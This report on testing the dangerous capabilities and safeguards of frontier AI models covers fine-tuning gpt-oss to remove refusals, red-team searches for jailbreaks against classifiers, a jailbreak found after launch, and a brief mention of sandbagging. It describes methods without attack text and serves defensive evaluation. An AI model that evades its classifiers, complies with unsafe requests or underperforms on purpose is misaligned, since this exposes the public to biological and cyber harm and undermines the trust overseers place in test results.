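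Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's cybersecurity capabilities with the safeguards off. The model wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defenses missing. The same test on Fable 5.1 would have measured a different model, because Fable's classifiers, separate systems that screen its traffic, pass most cyber requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

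The UK AI Security Institute also disabled cyber safeguards for the tests in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The target was a practice company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, broke into it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute notes that these results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

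Tests on a helpful-only model can still underestimate what the model is able to do. Anthropic's version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Training a model to stop refusing can also damage it, as seems to have happened in the sandbagging contest, where most scores fell. This training removes only refusals, so if a developer had hidden the knowledge with RMU, a helpful-only version would probably still answer with gibberish.

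Even an accurate measurement doesn't settle how much ability is too much. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but asked what score would have crossed it.

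### Harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone can download and retrain these models, and OpenAI can't ensure that every copy runs with classifiers. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker who had machine learning expertise, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

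Researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning the model kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols, and they trained the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking challenges.

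The biology training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so a high WMDP score after training would have proved little. Training on these questions would invalidate a test of removal but not a worst-case test, because an attacker benefits from a skill whether the model already had it or has just learned it.

The researchers compared the result with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 and with three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3):

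| Biology test | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge about creating biological threats | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers about creating biological threats | 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
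| TroubleshootingBench: problems with unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Significantly higher |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. In outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High in either field.

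The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the other models. But they warn that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little.

### What prompts alone would have missed

The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, so a tester who only asked the questions would have found no sign of ability. After fine-tuning, the model scored above the expert benchmark of 20%.

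A jailbreak might have recovered some of that ability. Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks on the other open models, which also refused to answer, but they report no such test of gpt-oss. Even a perfect jailbreak would have missed any ability the model gained from training with a browser. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals.

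In cybersecurity, testing with ordinary prompts would have missed very little, because the original model never refused the tests and extra training improved its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the five practice networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches.

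The study also shows how hard it is to judge data filtering from a model's answers. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data was not halved. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology. Halving the biology text therefore seems to have had little effect, perhaps because the remaining half covered much of the same material.

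Despite its title, the study gives only a lower bound on the worst case, as any finite set of attacks does. The study notes that its training sets were small and its tools simple, and that an attacker could retrain the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. It also estimates that the model would solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges if an attacker gave it 367 tries at each. That many tries is feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but much harder for someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

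### Scoring attacks on a closed service

Outside experts who attack a closed service often look for a universal jailbreak, meaning any technique that works on many requests, whether or not it uses a fixed piece of text. OpenAI describes giving the UK institute helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards and the internal reasoning of its safety monitors. The institute's team then searched for universal jailbreaks of the biology safeguards. Ordinary attackers have none of this access, so a failed search by such a team is better evidence that the safeguards work than a failed search by a customer.

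Another measure is how long experts need to jailbreak a model. AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. The figure covers only certain kinds of malicious request, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

Expert time is harder to interpret when nobody succeeds. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable alone. If such testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate, one every m hours on average, the chance of finding none in t hours is

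e^(−t/m).

With t = 74, this chance is still 5% when m is about 25, so the result is compatible with an average of one jailbreak every 25 hours. At that rate, a group that spent 1,000 hours would expect to find about 40. More skilled attackers might find them faster.

The count also depends on who decides what a jailbreak is. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that its policy allows the kinds of answers Fable gave. Four of the sessions eventually produced a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that such a model could have done about as well alone, but the card describes no test of this.

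In another test, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful information from Fable 5.1 on two of 100 dual-use questions (those with both harmless and harmful uses) and on none of 100 harmful ones. With no successes in 100 tries, the attacker's true success rate on harmful questions could still be as high as about 3%, and this limit applies only to this attacker and similar questions.

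Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, so these tests also show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a capability has been removed. Skilled testers spent 74 hours without getting a complete exploit from a model that readily writes exploits when its safeguards are off. The classifiers probably did much of the blocking, so the tests did not measure the model's own behavior alone.

Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity on four scales: how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. It uses these scales because success rates and hours don't measure how much harm a jailbreak could do. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak for Fable 5.1 that was critical under this framework.

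Developers also run fixed sets of known jailbreaks, which take little effort to run and repeat. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Such tests work well for detecting when a safeguard has weakened but are less informative about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. OpenAI therefore also ran new rounds of automated attacks on Astra.

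Red teams can miss jailbreaks, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 in mid-2026. Anthropic had tested the model's cyber safeguards with internal and external red teams, but a jailbreak discovered after launch still prompted US export controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks this jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but the rate for a new technique could be very different.

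### Testing each safeguard separately

A deployed service can look secure even when one of its safeguards isn't working. OpenAI combines the model's refusals with classifiers and later checks for abuse, so a working classifier can hide the fact that the model has stopped refusing.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model: one with every safeguard, one without the biological classifiers and one with no biological safeguards. One benchmark asked for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. The fully protected versions refused every request, but an early version without the classifiers rarely refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark.

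Testing only the finished service would have missed the fault. Customers were protected as long as the classifiers worked, but the model itself would have offered little protection against any attack that got past them. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after receiving access and four days before the release.

The way users reach a model also affects the result. Through Anthropic's programming interface, with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of single harmful requests. On the Claude.ai website, which adds safety instructions to the system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. The share of harmful responses was about 11 times as high without those instructions. Anthropic ran both tests without the classifiers that protect the real service, so neither result shows the failure rate customers would see.

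### What the published assessments cover

Anthropic's September card covers both ability and safeguards, but it has no section on harmful fine-tuning, and its section on the robustness of safeguards is limited to cybersecurity. Anthropic refers readers to its *Risk Report* (2026), a separate August document that covers all its models, for an explanation of why it considers the remaining biological risk low.

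OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also assesses biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities in one part and safeguards in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes fixed jailbreak tests and multi-turn jailbreaks.

Google DeepMind organizes its assessments by risk. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas: weapons information, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. The company takes an exploratory approach to a fifth, misalignment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates security measures from deployment measures. A jailbreak of the public service tests only the deployment measures, because prompting a model can't show whether someone could steal its weights.

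Some developers of open models have published much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed more than ten biological and chemical tests for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for the open-weight DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of other open-weight models had estimated possible harms from how often the model refused unsafe requests. That is a weak test for an open model, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing.

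### Matching the test to the attacker

Prompt attacks remain useful for testing closed services. Most customers can send only text, so a prompt attack tests what they could do. It also tests the whole service, including classifiers that a fine-tuning experiment would bypass. Outside researchers can run one without the weights, and a skilled person can find problems that automated attacks miss, as the human testers did with RMU. A developer who replaced jailbreak tests with fine-tuning would learn more about the model but might overlook a broken classifier.

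This case depends on attackers having only the access the service gives them. Once a developer releases the weights, an attacker can skip the classifiers and retrain the model. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same, which is why Anthropic includes protection against theft among its safeguards for biology. Customers who can fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service can also change its behavior, but the developer can still screen their training data and requests.

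Che and colleagues argue that tests based only on inputs and outputs can't fully assess realistic risks from open models. OpenAI adopted a similar standard in the gpt-oss model card, where it wrote that an assessment of an open release should cover the ways someone could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

Legal rules also influence these tests. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets its obligations under rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under it, outside evaluators test versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. This procedure goes beyond jailbreaking the released product, though the law may not require that.
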